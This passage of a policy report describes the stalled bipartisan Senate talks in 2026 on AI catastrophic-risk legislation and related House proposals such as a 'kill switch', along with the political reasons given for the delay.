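The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear whether the draft covered loss of control. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so a final bill that followed Cruz's description could have strengthened federal control over weapons risks while removing the duties on loss of control in California and New York.

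Cruz cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go and who should run the safety tests. By 29 September, the day company leaders signed the White House accord, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties and said he was frustrated by it.

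News reports mostly attribute the delay to politics. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) emphasises the lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. These objections apply equally to rules on misuse and rules on misalignment.

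Doubts about the evidence played some part. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", in a post that Solender quotes. He was rejecting the danger itself, and better tests might not have changed his mind. He was not entirely consistent, since two weeks later he hosted an accord that included a request for companies to monitor their models' alignment.

The role of lobbying is harder to assess. A lobbyist involved in the talks was among Reuters' sources for the draft, so industry had at least some access to the negotiations. But leaders of several large AI companies had just called for slower development, and the reports do not say that companies stopped the bill.

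Hawley and Blumenthal had already named a body to do the testing, and the disagreement was about which body it should be, so the lack of an agency was not the main obstacle either. Such disputes can still delay a law, and they are more likely when several agencies have a claim to the work and none is the obvious choice for misalignment.

In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want AI systems to include a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have a broader bill called the Frontier Act. Lieu also suggested a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House. They won both the House and the Senate in November.

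None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
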